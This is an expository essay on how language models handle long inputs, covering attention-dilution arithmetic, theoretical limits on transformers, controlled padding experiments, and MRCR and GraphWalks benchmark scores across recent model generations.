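A dense model keeps everything, but it also has to find the right token among all the others. Suppose the right token's score is Δ higher than the scores of the other n−1 tokens, which are all equal. Its share of the total weight is then

e^Δ / (e^Δ + n − 1).

In softmax attention over n tokens, if all the other tokens have equal scores, one token gets half the weight when its score exceeds theirs by ln(n−1). If that lead stays the same as the text grows, the token's weight falls toward zero.

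| Tokens in the input | Lead needed for half the weight | Weight of a token with a lead of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 96% |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 69% |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 18% |
| 1 million | 13.8 | 2% |
| 100 million | 18.4 | 0.02% |

The required lead grows by only 2.3 for every tenfold increase in length, which a model can manage. For a million tokens the lead must be about 13.8, which requires queries and keys that are large enough and point in sufficiently different directions. A lemma in *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* (2026) shows how many entries per vector are enough to fit a given number of directions without too much overlap. If no two directions may overlap by more than half, about 180 entries are enough for a thousand tokens and about 350 for a million. With 350 entries of size 1.2 or so, and the usual division by the square root of the number of entries, a matching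 key would lead all the others by about 13.8. Smaller vectors may also be enough.

Real inputs require a larger lead than the formula gives, because the other tokens' scores vary. If those scores have a standard deviation of 3, the occasional high scorers raise the required lead by about 4.5. Near-copies of the right passage are a bigger problem. If nine distractors match the question as well as the right passage does, the right passage gets at most a tenth of the weight, regardless of input length. Longer documents are likely to contain more such distractors, but that is a property of the documents rather than of attention.

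The formula also makes Amodei's explanation of the losses concrete. Suppose a model trained on 8,000-token sequences learns to give the right token a lead of 9, just enough for half the weight at that length. At a million tokens, the same lead gives that token less than 1 percent of the weight. Getting back to half would take an additional lead of only 4.8, but the model's training never required it.

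Michael Hahn's *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2020) considers a model with fixed weights and attention scores that stay within fixed bounds. In a text of n tokens, no token can then receive more than some constant divided by n of the attention, so changing one token changes the result less and less as the text grows. The answers to some questions depend on every single token. One example is parity, whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s, because flipping any digit flips the answer. On such questions, the model's confidence falls towards that of a coin toss as the text grows.

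In *softmax is not enough (for sharp out-of-distribution)*, Petar Veličković and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result for an even simpler task, finding the largest item in a list. A network trained to do this must spread its attention more and more evenly as the list grows beyond the lengths it was trained on. The last column of the table shows the same effect, which they proved for a whole class of networks.

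David Chiang and Peter Cholak showed in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) how much depends on the fixed bounds. They constructed a transformer, the network behind attention-based models, that computes parity correctly at every length. They also used layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales the vectors inside the model, to magnify the tiny differences that Hahn had identified. For tasks in which the model must focus on one position, they multiplied the scores by log n. A lead of 1 then becomes log n, which is enough to give that position half the weight at any length. Veličković and colleagues likewise propose adjusting the sharpness of attention to the input. Neither remedy requires more memory or comparisons.

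A language model computes its answer from the vector at the last token, which is stored with limited precision. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Federico Barbero and colleagues (2024) proved that some different inputs produce last-token vectors so close together that they round to the same values, so the model must answer both inputs alike. Counting is affected most, because attention returns an average. If 500 tokens in a million match, a simple averaging head returns 0.0005, and with 501 matches it returns 0.000501. The common 16-bit number format has about eight significant bits and usually can't distinguish these values. Higher precision would help but use more memory. A model can also count in smaller portions if it writes down the subtotals and adds them up.

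### How many look-ups fit in one pass

Each attention layer can make many look-ups at once, but a look-up that needs the result of another must happen in a later layer, as in the multi-hop task x1 = 123, x2 = x1, x3 = x2. A model such as Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers, has the same number of layers however long the input is.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that circuits of threshold gates, which switch on when enough of their inputs are on, can compute anything that a transformer of fixed depth and modest numerical precision can compute in one pass. The number of layers in these circuits doesn't grow with the input. Most complexity theorists believe that such circuits can't follow a chain of arbitrary length, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no such transformer can do so in a single pass either.

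A model can follow more links than it has layers, though. Clayton Sanford, Daniel Hsu and Matus Telgarsky showed in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) that a model can follow k links with about log k layers. In one layer, each entry retrieves the entry it refers to. In the next, it retrieves what that entry retrieved, which lies two links away. The distance doubles with each further layer, to four links, then eight, so ten or so layers can cover a thousand links. They also showed that substantially fewer than log k layers won't suffice, assuming a conjecture about parallel computers.

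Doubling works only if each link points to an earlier entry, because a language model reads from left to right and the vector at each token can draw only on earlier tokens. In the example, each variable refers to one already defined, so every entry can look up its target. If the text instead gives x3 = x2 first and x1 = 123 last, the entries refer to later ones and their look-ups fail. A later entry could look back for those that refer to it, but if there are many, it has no room to record them all. The last token may then have to follow the chain itself, one link per layer. According to *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* (Ding, 2026), Chen, Peng and Wu used this to prove the first lower bound for multi-layer models of this kind that doesn't rely on an unproven conjecture. For a fixed number of layers L, a model needs vectors whose size grows as a power of n to compose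 L functions one after another. Long inputs don't cause this difficulty by themselves, but they can contain longer chains and worse arrangements of the links.

Ding's own theorem concerns sparse attention, in which each token attends to only k chosen others. The input is a table of N random bits followed by about log N blocks of more bits. Each block gives one digit of an address, depending on whether it has an odd or even number of 1s, and the answer is the table entry at that address. Two layers of dense attention solve this perfectly. A sparse model with L layers is barely more accurate than a coin toss whenever k is below N^(c/(L−1)), where c is a constant less than 1. This is a stronger kind of result than the cost bounds because it holds for typical random inputs and doesn't depend on a conjecture.

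The theorem gives little support to Ding's suggestion that sparse attention may explain why open-weight models, whose developers mostly use it, have fallen further behind closed ones since mid-2026. For a table of a million bits, a three-layer sparse model fails if k, the number of tokens it chooses, is well under a thousand. DeepSeek's models choose 2,048, and Ding's matching construction shows that three layers are then enough to solve the task exactly. Deployed models have dozens of layers. Sparse attention may still make these models worse in practice, but this limit does not prevent them from solving the task at this size.

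### Writing the steps down

A model can also gain depth by writing out intermediate steps, because each token it produces becomes part of the input to the next pass through the layers. To follow a thousand links, it can follow a few, write down where it has got to, and continue. Merrill and Sabharwal show in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024) that this adds little if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length. A number of steps proportional to the input length adds clear new abilities. With polynomially many steps, an idealised transformer can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time, a class that covers nearly all practical computation.

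A newer question is how many tokens a task needs. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, worked out the number for several problems to within logarithmic factors. *The Scratchpad Complexity of Autoregressive Multiplication with Hard Attention* (2026) analyzes multiplication in a similar way. Both papers' proofs assume hard attention, in which a head takes only its top-scoring tokens instead of a weighted average, and the multiplication paper warns that its bounds do not measure what deployed systems need.

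For a rough estimate of the price, suppose a question about a million-token input needs a thousand dependent look-ups and the model writes ten tokens for each. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, those 10,000 tokens cost 40 cents, while reading the input costs $8. At 100 tokens a second, writing them takes less than two minutes. If the task is instead to write a note on every token, the output is at least as long as the input and costs $40 or more.

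Errors may be a bigger problem than the number of tokens needed. The theorems assume that the model carries out each step perfectly. A model that gets each look-up right 99.9 percent of the time and doesn't check its work will get all of a thousand look-ups right only 37 percent of the time. Checking takes more tokens, and it works only if the model can recognise its mistakes.

### Prices, limits and training

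For a model with dense attention and no limit on output length, the bound on computation means that long inputs need more computation, and the depth bound means that they need more tokens. Dilution takes even less to overcome, since sharper scores require almost no extra computation or tokens once a model has learned to produce them. The counting argument is a hard limit only for a model that discards the text, and the depth results are hard limits only for a model that must answer in a single pass. Rounding falls in between, because remedies exist but a model has to use them.

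The theory alone favors Amodei. None of these results rules out a dense model reasoning over a million tokens, or over 100 million if someone pays for the compute. But the constructions that get around the limits show only that there are weights that solve parity or follow a chain. Amodei's position also requires training on available text to find such weights, and no theorem here shows that it will. Patel's complaint is about trained models, so none of the four results refutes it.

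## Experiments that lengthen the input and keep the question the same

The theorems don't establish how well trained models use a long input, so researchers have to measure it. Longer documents usually come with harder questions, so comparing scores on short and long documents mixes the effect of length with the effect of difficulty. A cleaner experiment keeps the question and the facts needed to answer it the same, adds text the model doesn't need, and compares accuracy with and without that text.

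Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) set out the requirements for such an experiment in *Same Task, More Tokens*. The relevant facts must stay identical at every length, the added text must not contradict them, and the experimenter must control where in the input the facts appear. The model must get the answer from the text rather than from memory, so the researchers used invented people and rooms. The model must also answer most of the questions correctly in the short version, because otherwise its accuracy has little room to fall.

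If accuracy falls when an experiment adds text but keeps the question the same, the added text caused the fall. Few benchmarks support so strong an inference, but it doesn't show which effect of the added text was responsible. Adding text makes the input longer, moves the facts needed to answer farther from the question, changes their position relative to the beginning and end, and may introduce material that resembles them. Any of these changes could lower accuracy, and the studies differ mainly in which of them they vary.

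### Where the fact stands

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages for each question. One passage contained the answer, and the others were the passages without the answer that a search system rated most relevant. The researchers moved the passage with the answer from front to back and left the others unchanged.

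Models usually did best when the passage containing the answer came first or last and worst when it was in the middle, so a plot of accuracy against position is U-shaped. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3 percent of the questions correctly when it had only that passage, and 56.1 percent from memory with no passages. With 20 or 30 passages and the one containing the answer in the worst position, it scored lower than it did with no passages.

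"Lost in the Middle" also reports two results that bear on Amodei's argument. The version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a 16,000-token window did no better than the 4,000-token version on inputs that fit both, so the longer window hadn't improved the model's use of its text. The paper also tested models of an older design, in which one network reads the input and another writes the answer. The position of the relevant text made little difference to these models when the input was no longer than the sequences they had trained on. On longer inputs, they were more accurate when that text was near the beginning or end than when it was in the middle. This is what we would expect from the mismatch between training and serving that Amodei describes, although these models have a different design from those behind today's chatbots.

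All these models are obsolete, and the U-shaped effect of position has not held up as a general law. *HELMET* (2024) tested different positions in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and reports that models favoured recent text and often used the middle better than the beginning. In 2025, Hong and colleagues tested 11 positions on a simple retrieval task and found no notable difference. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) showed that training on examples in which any position might hold the answer can also shrink the effect.

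But the U-shaped position effect hasn't disappeared. *General Decision Models* (October 2026) covers DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that picks from a limited set of answers instead of writing freely. At 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, all three made the least use of a supporting sentence when it was near the middle of the input. The effect therefore seems to vary with the model and the task, so it is unlikely to be a property of attention itself.

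### How much text surrounds it

In one of Levy and colleagues' tasks, the input states that Julie Baker is younger than Julian Barton and, in another paragraph, that Samantha Arnold is younger than Julie Baker. The model must say whether Samantha Arnold is younger than Julian Barton. The researchers wrote 100 problems for each of three such tasks and lengthened each problem from about 250 tokens to 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000.

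Average accuracy across five models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, fell from 92 percent to 68 percent as the input grew to 3,000 tokens. The questions are true-or-false, so guessing gets half right, and the models' margin over guessing shrank from 42 points to 18.

Levy and colleagues were surprised to find that padding with passages from unrelated books reduced accuracy more than padding with paragraphs from the same task about other people. Accuracy fell even when the padding was only copies of the two relevant paragraphs, so that the model had no irrelevant text to search through or ignore. That drop was smaller for the two OpenAI models.

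Amodei's explanation, a mismatch between training and serving lengths, can't account for the loss at 3,000 tokens, which is shorter than the usual pre-training sequence. Something else about the padded inputs must have been unfamiliar to the models or difficult for them.

Better training recovered some of the loss. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) reports that training Microsoft's Phi-4 to write out its reasoning significantly improved its score on the same test, enough to overtake GPT-4o.

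*GSM-Infinite* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much harder test. Its program generates school arithmetic problems as networks of related quantities. For example, tomatoes cost a dollar and eggs cost twice as much as tomatoes. To lengthen a problem, the program adds quantities that depend on the needed ones but don't affect the answer, such as a cheese that costs three dollars more than the eggs. The score is the area under a curve of accuracy against the number of arithmetic steps, so models that solve problems with more steps score higher. The table gives the scores of five of the ten models.

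| Model | No padding | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3,606 | 935 | 477 | 314 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2,842 | 1,182 | 896 | 813 |
| Mistral Large | 2,508 | 914 | 564 | 319 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2,187 | 927 | 682 | 564 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,542 | 479 | 395 | 356 |

DeepSeek-V3 ranked first of the ten models without padding and seventh at 32,000 tokens, so performance on short inputs was evidently a poor predictor of performance on long ones.

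These are enormous losses, but I think length deserves only part of the blame.

Zhou and colleagues also used a search tool to pick out the relevant passages. This did better than Llama 3.1 70B alone when the padding was random sentences, but the tool couldn't tell the program's own padding from the real problem. Working out which quantities matter takes reasoning, so the padded problems are harder as well as longer. Zhou and colleagues found reasoning models too slow or costly to test at these lengths, although DeepSeek-R1 scored more than twice as high as DeepSeek-V3 on problems without padding.

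*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (October 2026) tries to separate length from difficulty in logical proofs. In its first set of problems, every statement in the input was part of the proof, so longer inputs always meant longer proofs. In a statistical model fitted to those results, length accounted for nearly all of the loss in accuracy. The researchers then asked questions of different depths about the same input. Accuracy fell as the input grew at a fixed depth. It also fell as the proof deepened at a fixed input length, an effect the first analysis had missed.

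### Questions that share no words with the answer

In simple retrieval tests, the question repeats words from the planted sentence. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes the shared words. In one example, the question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the only clue is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. To answer, the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki.

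NoLiMa ran 7,540 tests at each length from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, on models advertised as supporting at least 128,000. Accuracy dropped well below that limit. Newer models such as GPT-4.1 did better, but their scores still declined with length.

Hong and colleagues point out that 72.4 percent of these question pairs depend on outside knowledge, so a model could fail because it doesn't know about the museum. For each of two questions, they wrote eight planted sentences that required no outside facts and varied how closely each one resembled the question. In short inputs, the better models found even the sentences that were less similar to the question. As the irrelevant text grew, accuracy on those sentences fell faster than on the more similar ones. The models had found the same sentences in short inputs, so the wording alone can't explain the drop.

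Two papers from late 2026 also found that accuracy on NoLiMa, or a version of it, falls as the input grows. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B fell from 36.7 percent at 4,000 tokens to 17.2 percent at 32,000, and the smaller Qwen3-4B fell from 30.6 to 4.0. The paper's change to the position encoding raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores to 56.5 and 29.1 percent, but the model still lost about half its accuracy over the same range. In *General Decision Models*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 also lost accuracy between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens. This result is more telling, because the two Qwen models are small and scored low even at 4,000 tokens.

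### Distractors and rival facts

Hong and colleagues made 194,480 requests to 18 models across their retrieval experiments. One question asked for the best writing advice the author got from a college classmate. The four distractors, which a careful reader could rule out, were a professor's best tip, the college classmate's worst tip, a high-school classmate's advice, and advice the author no longer valued.

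One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew with the length of the input. Claude models tended to decline to answer when unsure, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. All 18 models did better when the researchers shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text. Nobody has a good explanation for this, but it shows that the harm from irrelevant tokens can depend on more than their number.

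Chroma also tested models on 306 questions about past chats, a task closer to everyday use. Models received either the full chat history, which averaged about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, which averaged about 300. Every model family did much better with the short version. Turning on reasoning improved results on both versions but did not close the gap. Chroma makes retrieval tools, so it has a commercial interest in long inputs working badly, but it has published its code.

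In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Yinuo Liu (2026) argues that the content of the added text causes nearly all of the drop in retrieval accuracy. The model had to find the number in a planted sentence, "The secret code of the river is 4821". Liu kept the length and the sentence's position fixed and changed only the filler. With random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence as filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed at or above 96 percent accuracy up to 32,000 tokens. With other "secret code" sentences as filler, it scored between 11 and 21 percent.

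That second result is less impressive than it sounds. Liu drew the nouns at random from a list of 51, so a 32,000-token input contained about 50 filler sentences that gave a different code for the river. Nothing marked the original code as the correct one, so even a perfect reader would have had to guess. Without a single right answer, the test no longer kept the question the same. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens that happened to contain no other code for the river, accuracy stayed at 97 percent or above, even among dozens of similar sentences about other things.

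The neutral-filler result is much better supported, and it is evidence against the idea that length alone ruins retrieval, though it covers only small models and a very easy task. On every trial, Liu measured how much attention the model gave to the planted sentence. That measure explained 35 to 58 percent of the variation in the loss, while length explained at most 8 percent. This fits the dilution formula, in which a few high-scoring tokens can receive more weight than thousands of low-scoring ones.

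Reasoning doesn't seem to protect a model from misleading material. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added an irrelevant passage to graduate economics exam questions. Models that reason by default scored higher overall, but they lost as much accuracy to the passage as models with no reasoning mode did.

### When the model can recite the facts

A model might fail on long inputs because it can't find what it needs. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to rule this out in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put the facts at the start of the input and the question at the end, with filler between them, and separately asked the model to copy out the facts and the question word for word.

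With 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B copied everything perfectly for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge questions, but its accuracy on those questions still dropped by 24.2 percent. When the task was to add three variables from a list of 50, most of the drop came within 7,000 tokens.

They then made the filler progressively less distracting:

- With whitespace in place of the essays, Llama's accuracy on the adding task still dropped by 48 percent at 30,000 tokens.
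- With the whitespace moved to the front, so that the facts stood right before the question, Llama and Mistral 7B still lost up to 20 and 17 percent.
- With the filler masked, so that the model could attend only to the facts and the question, Llama's adding score fell from 97 percent to 47.

The masked version is the most striking because diluted attention can't explain it. The model attends to no extra tokens, and the input differs from the short one only in its position encoding, which puts the question 30,000 places after the facts.

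When Liu masked neutral filler in the retrieval task, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about 50 percent at 32,000 tokens, compared with nearly 100 percent when the same filler was visible. Liu's explanation is that masking makes positions in the text suddenly jump ahead by thousands, which no model encounters in training. Whitespace is also a dubious control. On general-knowledge questions at 4,096 tokens, the same model scored 59.1 percent with no filler, 57.5 percent with neutral text, 53.9 percent with the text masked, and 36.0 percent with whitespace.

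So the two supposedly cleanest tests of length probably measured, in good part, how badly models handle strange inputs. This objection doesn't apply to the essay result, since essays are ordinary text, or to a remedy that Du and colleagues tried. They had Mistral 7B copy out the facts and then answer from the copy in a fresh request. On school maths problems with about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised its accuracy from 35.5 to 66.7 percent, not far below the 76.2 percent it reached with the same method without essays.

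Larger commercial models lost much less. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 got every adding problem right with 30,000 whitespace tokens inserted into the input, and GPT-4o lost 7 points on the maths problems. Claude's results are hard to trust because the published table has identical figures for it on two unrelated tasks.

### Reasoning models that stop early

In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five reasoning models 400 olympiad-style maths problems, once alone and once after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays. The prompt labelled the plays "old data", which made it easy to tell that they were irrelevant to the problem.

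| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens alone | Reasoning tokens after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

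With longer inputs, every model reasoned for fewer tokens and got fewer problems right. On a set of 500 easier maths problems, adding a few hundred irrelevant tokens reduced Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18 percent, and longer additions cut it by about half. An unrelated earlier exchange in the same chat had a similar effect. Replacing the Shakespeare text with mathematical lemmas and their proofs made almost no difference.

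Shorter reasoning didn't always reduce accuracy by much. On a set of graduate-level science questions, an earlier chat exchange cut Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning by 74 percent, but its accuracy fell only from 89.6 to 88.7 percent. The researchers also ran 30 of the olympiad problems 50 times each with and without the plays. Both Gemma and gpt-oss-120b lost accuracy mostly on the medium and hard problems. Double-checking an easy answer usually wastes tokens, but it may catch a mistake on a hard problem.

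The reasoning showed no sign of confusion. Qwen3-32B occasionally wrote that the user had included some of *Coriolanus*, then continued with the geometry. With the plays placed before the problem, it reached its first candidate answer somewhat sooner, after 698 tokens instead of 797. The reasoning after that answer, where a model normally checks its work, shrank by 36 percent.

An experiment on unfinished reasoning makes the cause clearer. The researchers cut the last 64 tokens from pieces of reasoning and had the model rewrite them with different amounts of Shakespeare in front. The model ended its reasoning 21 percent of the time with no Shakespeare and 46 percent of the time with 16,000 tokens of it. With the 16,000 tokens, it also wrote words such as "wait" and "but" about half as often. Of the partial solutions it had produced without added text, it gave 62 percent the top confidence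 rating when it saw them alone and 90 percent when 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare came first.

Rodionov and colleagues tried several ways to make the models reason longer. A prompt asking for maximum effort made gpt-oss-120b write about 14 percent more with or without the plays, so the plays still halved its reasoning. Adding "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of Gemma's reasoning raised its score from 67.0 to 68.3 percent. When they removed the plays before the same extra check, the score rose to 71.8, close to the 72.7 it got on the problems alone. Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.5 with the extra check and 69.3 when the plays were removed first, still far below its original 74.5. Too little checking is therefore only part of the problem, because the checks also work less well with irrelevant text in the window.

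Models' tendency to reason less after long irrelevant text seems to come from training. Among versions of the open model Olmo 3 7B from different stages of its development, the one without reasoning training wrote about a quarter more when Shakespeare came before the question, while the three with it wrote 20 to 29 percent less. The researchers then trained one of these further on a mixture that included problems preceded by up to 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text. This took about a day on eight H100 chips. With this training, the model reasoned for nearly as long after 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare as without them.

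The model's accuracy recovered less than the length of its reasoning. Before the extra training, adding Shakespeare to the input lowered its accuracy on the 500 maths problems by 3.1 points, and afterwards by 2.3. With 32,000 tokens of earlier conversation instead, the loss went from 5.4 points to 6.3. Each of these changes is only about five problems, so the figures can't show whether the training helped accuracy at all. They do show that a model can recover the length of its reasoning without recovering all of its accuracy.

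### Whether the losses point to a deeper limit

None of these experiments demonstrates a failure that no amount of money can fix, because such a failure would have to persist in a model that trained on long inputs and used as much reasoning as it could. Rodionov and colleagues allowed up to 80,000 reasoning tokens, but the models stopped below 30,000 on average, leaving tokens they could have used to check their work. *Lost in Context* (2026) similarly argues that models often misjudge how much effort a problem needs when the input is long, and that this limits them in addition to any shortage of capacity.

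Models also differ in how much extra text hurts them, which is evidence against a fixed limit. The same 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare lowered gpt-oss-120b's score by almost ten points and Gemini 3 Flash's by two and a half. Whitespace that halved Llama 3.1 8B's score on adding three numbers did not change GPT-4o's. Developers evidently can make models more robust to extra text, whether through scale, better data or something they haven't published.

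These experiments count against Amodei's particular explanation, a mismatch between training and serving lengths. Levy and colleagues found that performance dropped at 3,000 tokens, and Qwen3.5-27B began to shorten its reasoning after a few hundred. Models are routinely trained on sequences of that length. Their training may rarely include a hard problem preceded by a lot of unrelated text, and longer training sequences wouldn't necessarily add such examples. His broader claim, that the remedy lies in training, could still be right.

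Most of the models in these studies have successors, and Liu's November experiments used models of 7 billion weights or fewer, which limits what we can conclude about today's best models. *General Decision Models* tests more current models, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro still lost accuracy between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens. That is under 2 percent of the million-token window DeepSeek designed it for, so a nearly full window can't explain the loss. Because the test stops at 16,000 tokens, it can't show whether the loss grows steadily up to a million tokens or levels off, as Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores on GSM-Infinite began to do.

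## How successive models score on long-input tests

Following one test across several generations of models helps show whether the losses from long inputs are shrinking, but this is difficult because tests stop separating models as the models improve. The first popular test, Needle in a Haystack, hid a single fact in a long text. RULER added more planted items and some distractors, as nrehiew recounts. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 RULER's aggregation tasks no longer separated the strongest models, and leaves them out of its own benchmark for that reason.

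Two harder tests, MRCR and GraphWalks, give the most useful record for 2026. OpenAI published both.

### Returning the third of eight poems

In Multi-Round Co-Reference Resolution (MRCR), the model reads a long conversation in which a user asks for one piece of writing after another, and some of the requests are identical. The user might ask for a poem about rain eight times, at points far apart, and receive eight different poems. The model then has to reproduce one of them, say the third. Eight identical requests is the hardest setting, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI corrected the test in December 2025, and the corrected version is called MRCR v2.

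In a simple retrieval test, only one passage matches the question, but here eight poems match it equally well, so a single look-up would spread its attention over all of them. The model has to find the poems, put them in order and copy out the right one. If it overlooks the first, it returns the fourth when asked for the third.

The usual score is the mean match ratio, which is the average similarity between the returned text and the correct text across all questions. A model that found all eight poems and picked one at random would score 12.5 percent, plus whatever credit the wrong poems earned for resembling the right one.

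### Scores near a million tokens

The table lists scores on the eight-item version, roughly in order of model release. The first five rows come from Anthropic's system card. The GPT-5.4 score comes from *Opus 4.7 Part 2* by the blogger thezvi. The Claude Opus 4.7 scores come from the website All Things How, which took them from that model's system card. OpenAI published the last two rows when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

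| Model | 128,000–256,000 tokens | 256,000–512,000 tokens | 512,000–1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.8% | – | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.4% | – | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.9% | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.5% | – | 32.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | – | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% | – | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 100.0% | 96.3% |

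The companies label their length bands differently. Anthropic's "256K" band covers inputs of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, while OpenAI's lower band starts at 256,000. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore scored 91.5 percent on inputs about twice as long as those on which Opus 4.6 scored 91.9 percent. The top bands appear to cover the same range.

The developers also ran the test differently. Anthropic averaged five runs of Opus 4.6 and let it write up to 64,000 reasoning tokens, while OpenAI reports the best score at any effort setting. The scores for the Gemini models and GPT-5.2 come from Context Arena, a site that runs the test independently. Context Arena scored GPT-5.2 at 63.9 percent, while OpenAI had reported 70.0, so a gap of five or six points between two models in the table may not reflect a real difference between them.

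Claude's tokenizer also splits some of the longest conversations into more than a million tokens. These don't fit in the context window Anthropic sells, so Anthropic ran them on an internal version. On the conversations that do fit, the score was within a point of the published score.

These differences are small compared with the gains. Sonnet 4.5 scored about as well as random guessing, and did worse on the shorter inputs than on the longer ones, which suggests that it couldn't do the task at either length. About a year later, Astra returned the right text almost every time. Near a million tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol was 26 points short of a perfect score, while Astra was less than 4 points short. Astra also lost less on longer inputs, dropping 3.7 points between OpenAI's two length bands, compared with almost 18 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

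Willison wrote on the day of the release that OpenAI "may have vanquished one of the ongoing challenges with long context processing". That seems about right for this task at these lengths. People who took the low scores of late 2025 as evidence of a fixed limit on attention would have to explain why scores rose so much in a year.

The reason for the improvement is less clear. OpenAI attributes Astra's abilities in general to pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment research, but does not separately explain its long-input scores. Astra may have been trained on longer texts, as Amodei recommends, or it may reason more carefully. It may also have been trained on puzzles like those in the test. A program can generate any number of conversations with eight identical requests, so a developer can train a model on the format without using the published questions. A model trained this way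 could become excellent at MRCR but improve much less on other tasks.

### A newer model that did worse

Claude Opus 4.7 came out in spring 2026, a few months after Opus 4.6, and was better at most things. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, it scored 87.6 percent, up from 80.8 for Opus 4.6, according to All Things How. But on MRCR, a long-input test, it scored 32.2 percent near a million tokens, down from 78.3 for Opus 4.6.

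thezvi's understanding is that Opus 4.6 reached its score with a very large budget of reasoning tokens, which Opus 4.7 doesn't support. Anthropic's figures complicate this. It also tested Opus 4.6 in a mode where the model itself decides how long to reason. In that mode, at maximum effort, it scored 93.0 percent on the shorter inputs and 76.0 percent on the longer ones, almost the same as with the fixed budget. Opus 4.6 therefore didn't need a fixed budget to do well. Opus 4.7 may still have chosen to reason less, which would fit the shortened reasoning that Rodionov and colleagues measured when they put Shakespeare in front of maths problems.

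Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, wrote that Anthropic had kept the MRCR score in the system card for scientific honesty but was phasing the test out. He explained that MRCR piles up distractors to trick the model, which isn't how people use long inputs, and that Anthropic cares more about applied work on long inputs than about retrieving planted items. He said that GraphWalks was a better signal and that Opus 4.7 had done very well on long programming tasks inside the company.

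A company whose score has just fallen by more than half has an obvious motive to find fault with the test. His second reason has some support, because Opus 4.7 did improve on GraphWalks. The first is harder to accept, because working agents routinely encounter near-identical passages. An agent that has edited a file eight times has eight versions of it in its history and needs to identify the latest.

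Opus 4.7 scored lower than Opus 4.6 on this task even though its general ability was higher, so long-input ability doesn't always rise with other abilities. The drop can't be due to a limit that Anthropic had never passed, because Opus 4.6 had done the task well. Long-input ability more likely depends on specific choices in training and on how much a model reasons, and a developer can lose it while improving other things.

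### Following arrows through a network

A GraphWalks input is a long list of arrows between points, and each point has a meaningless string of letters and digits for a name. Suppose the list contains A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E and C→F, scattered among thousands of others. The test asks one of two things:

- Parents: which points have an arrow leading to E? The answer is C.
- Breadth-first search, or BFS: which points lie exactly two steps from A? The answer is D, E and F.

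The parents question is a retrieval task that may have several right answers. The model only has to find the arrows that point to E. BFS is a multi-hop task, because the model can't look for arrows out of B and C until it has found B and C. Early mistakes also carry forward, so a model that misses C in the first step misses both E and F in the second.

The score, called F1, penalizes a model both for naming wrong points and for missing correct ones. If the correct answer has ten points and the model names eight, six of them correct, then 75 percent of its points are correct and it found 60 percent of the correct ones. F1 is the harmonic mean of these two percentages, about 67 percent.

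Anthropic corrected two faults in the test before using it. Many questions have no matching points, and OpenAI's suggested scoring gave zero to a model that correctly answered with an empty list. The BFS questions also didn't make clear whether the answer should include nearer points. Both faults would lower a good model's score, so Anthropic's figures aren't directly comparable with scores on the original version.

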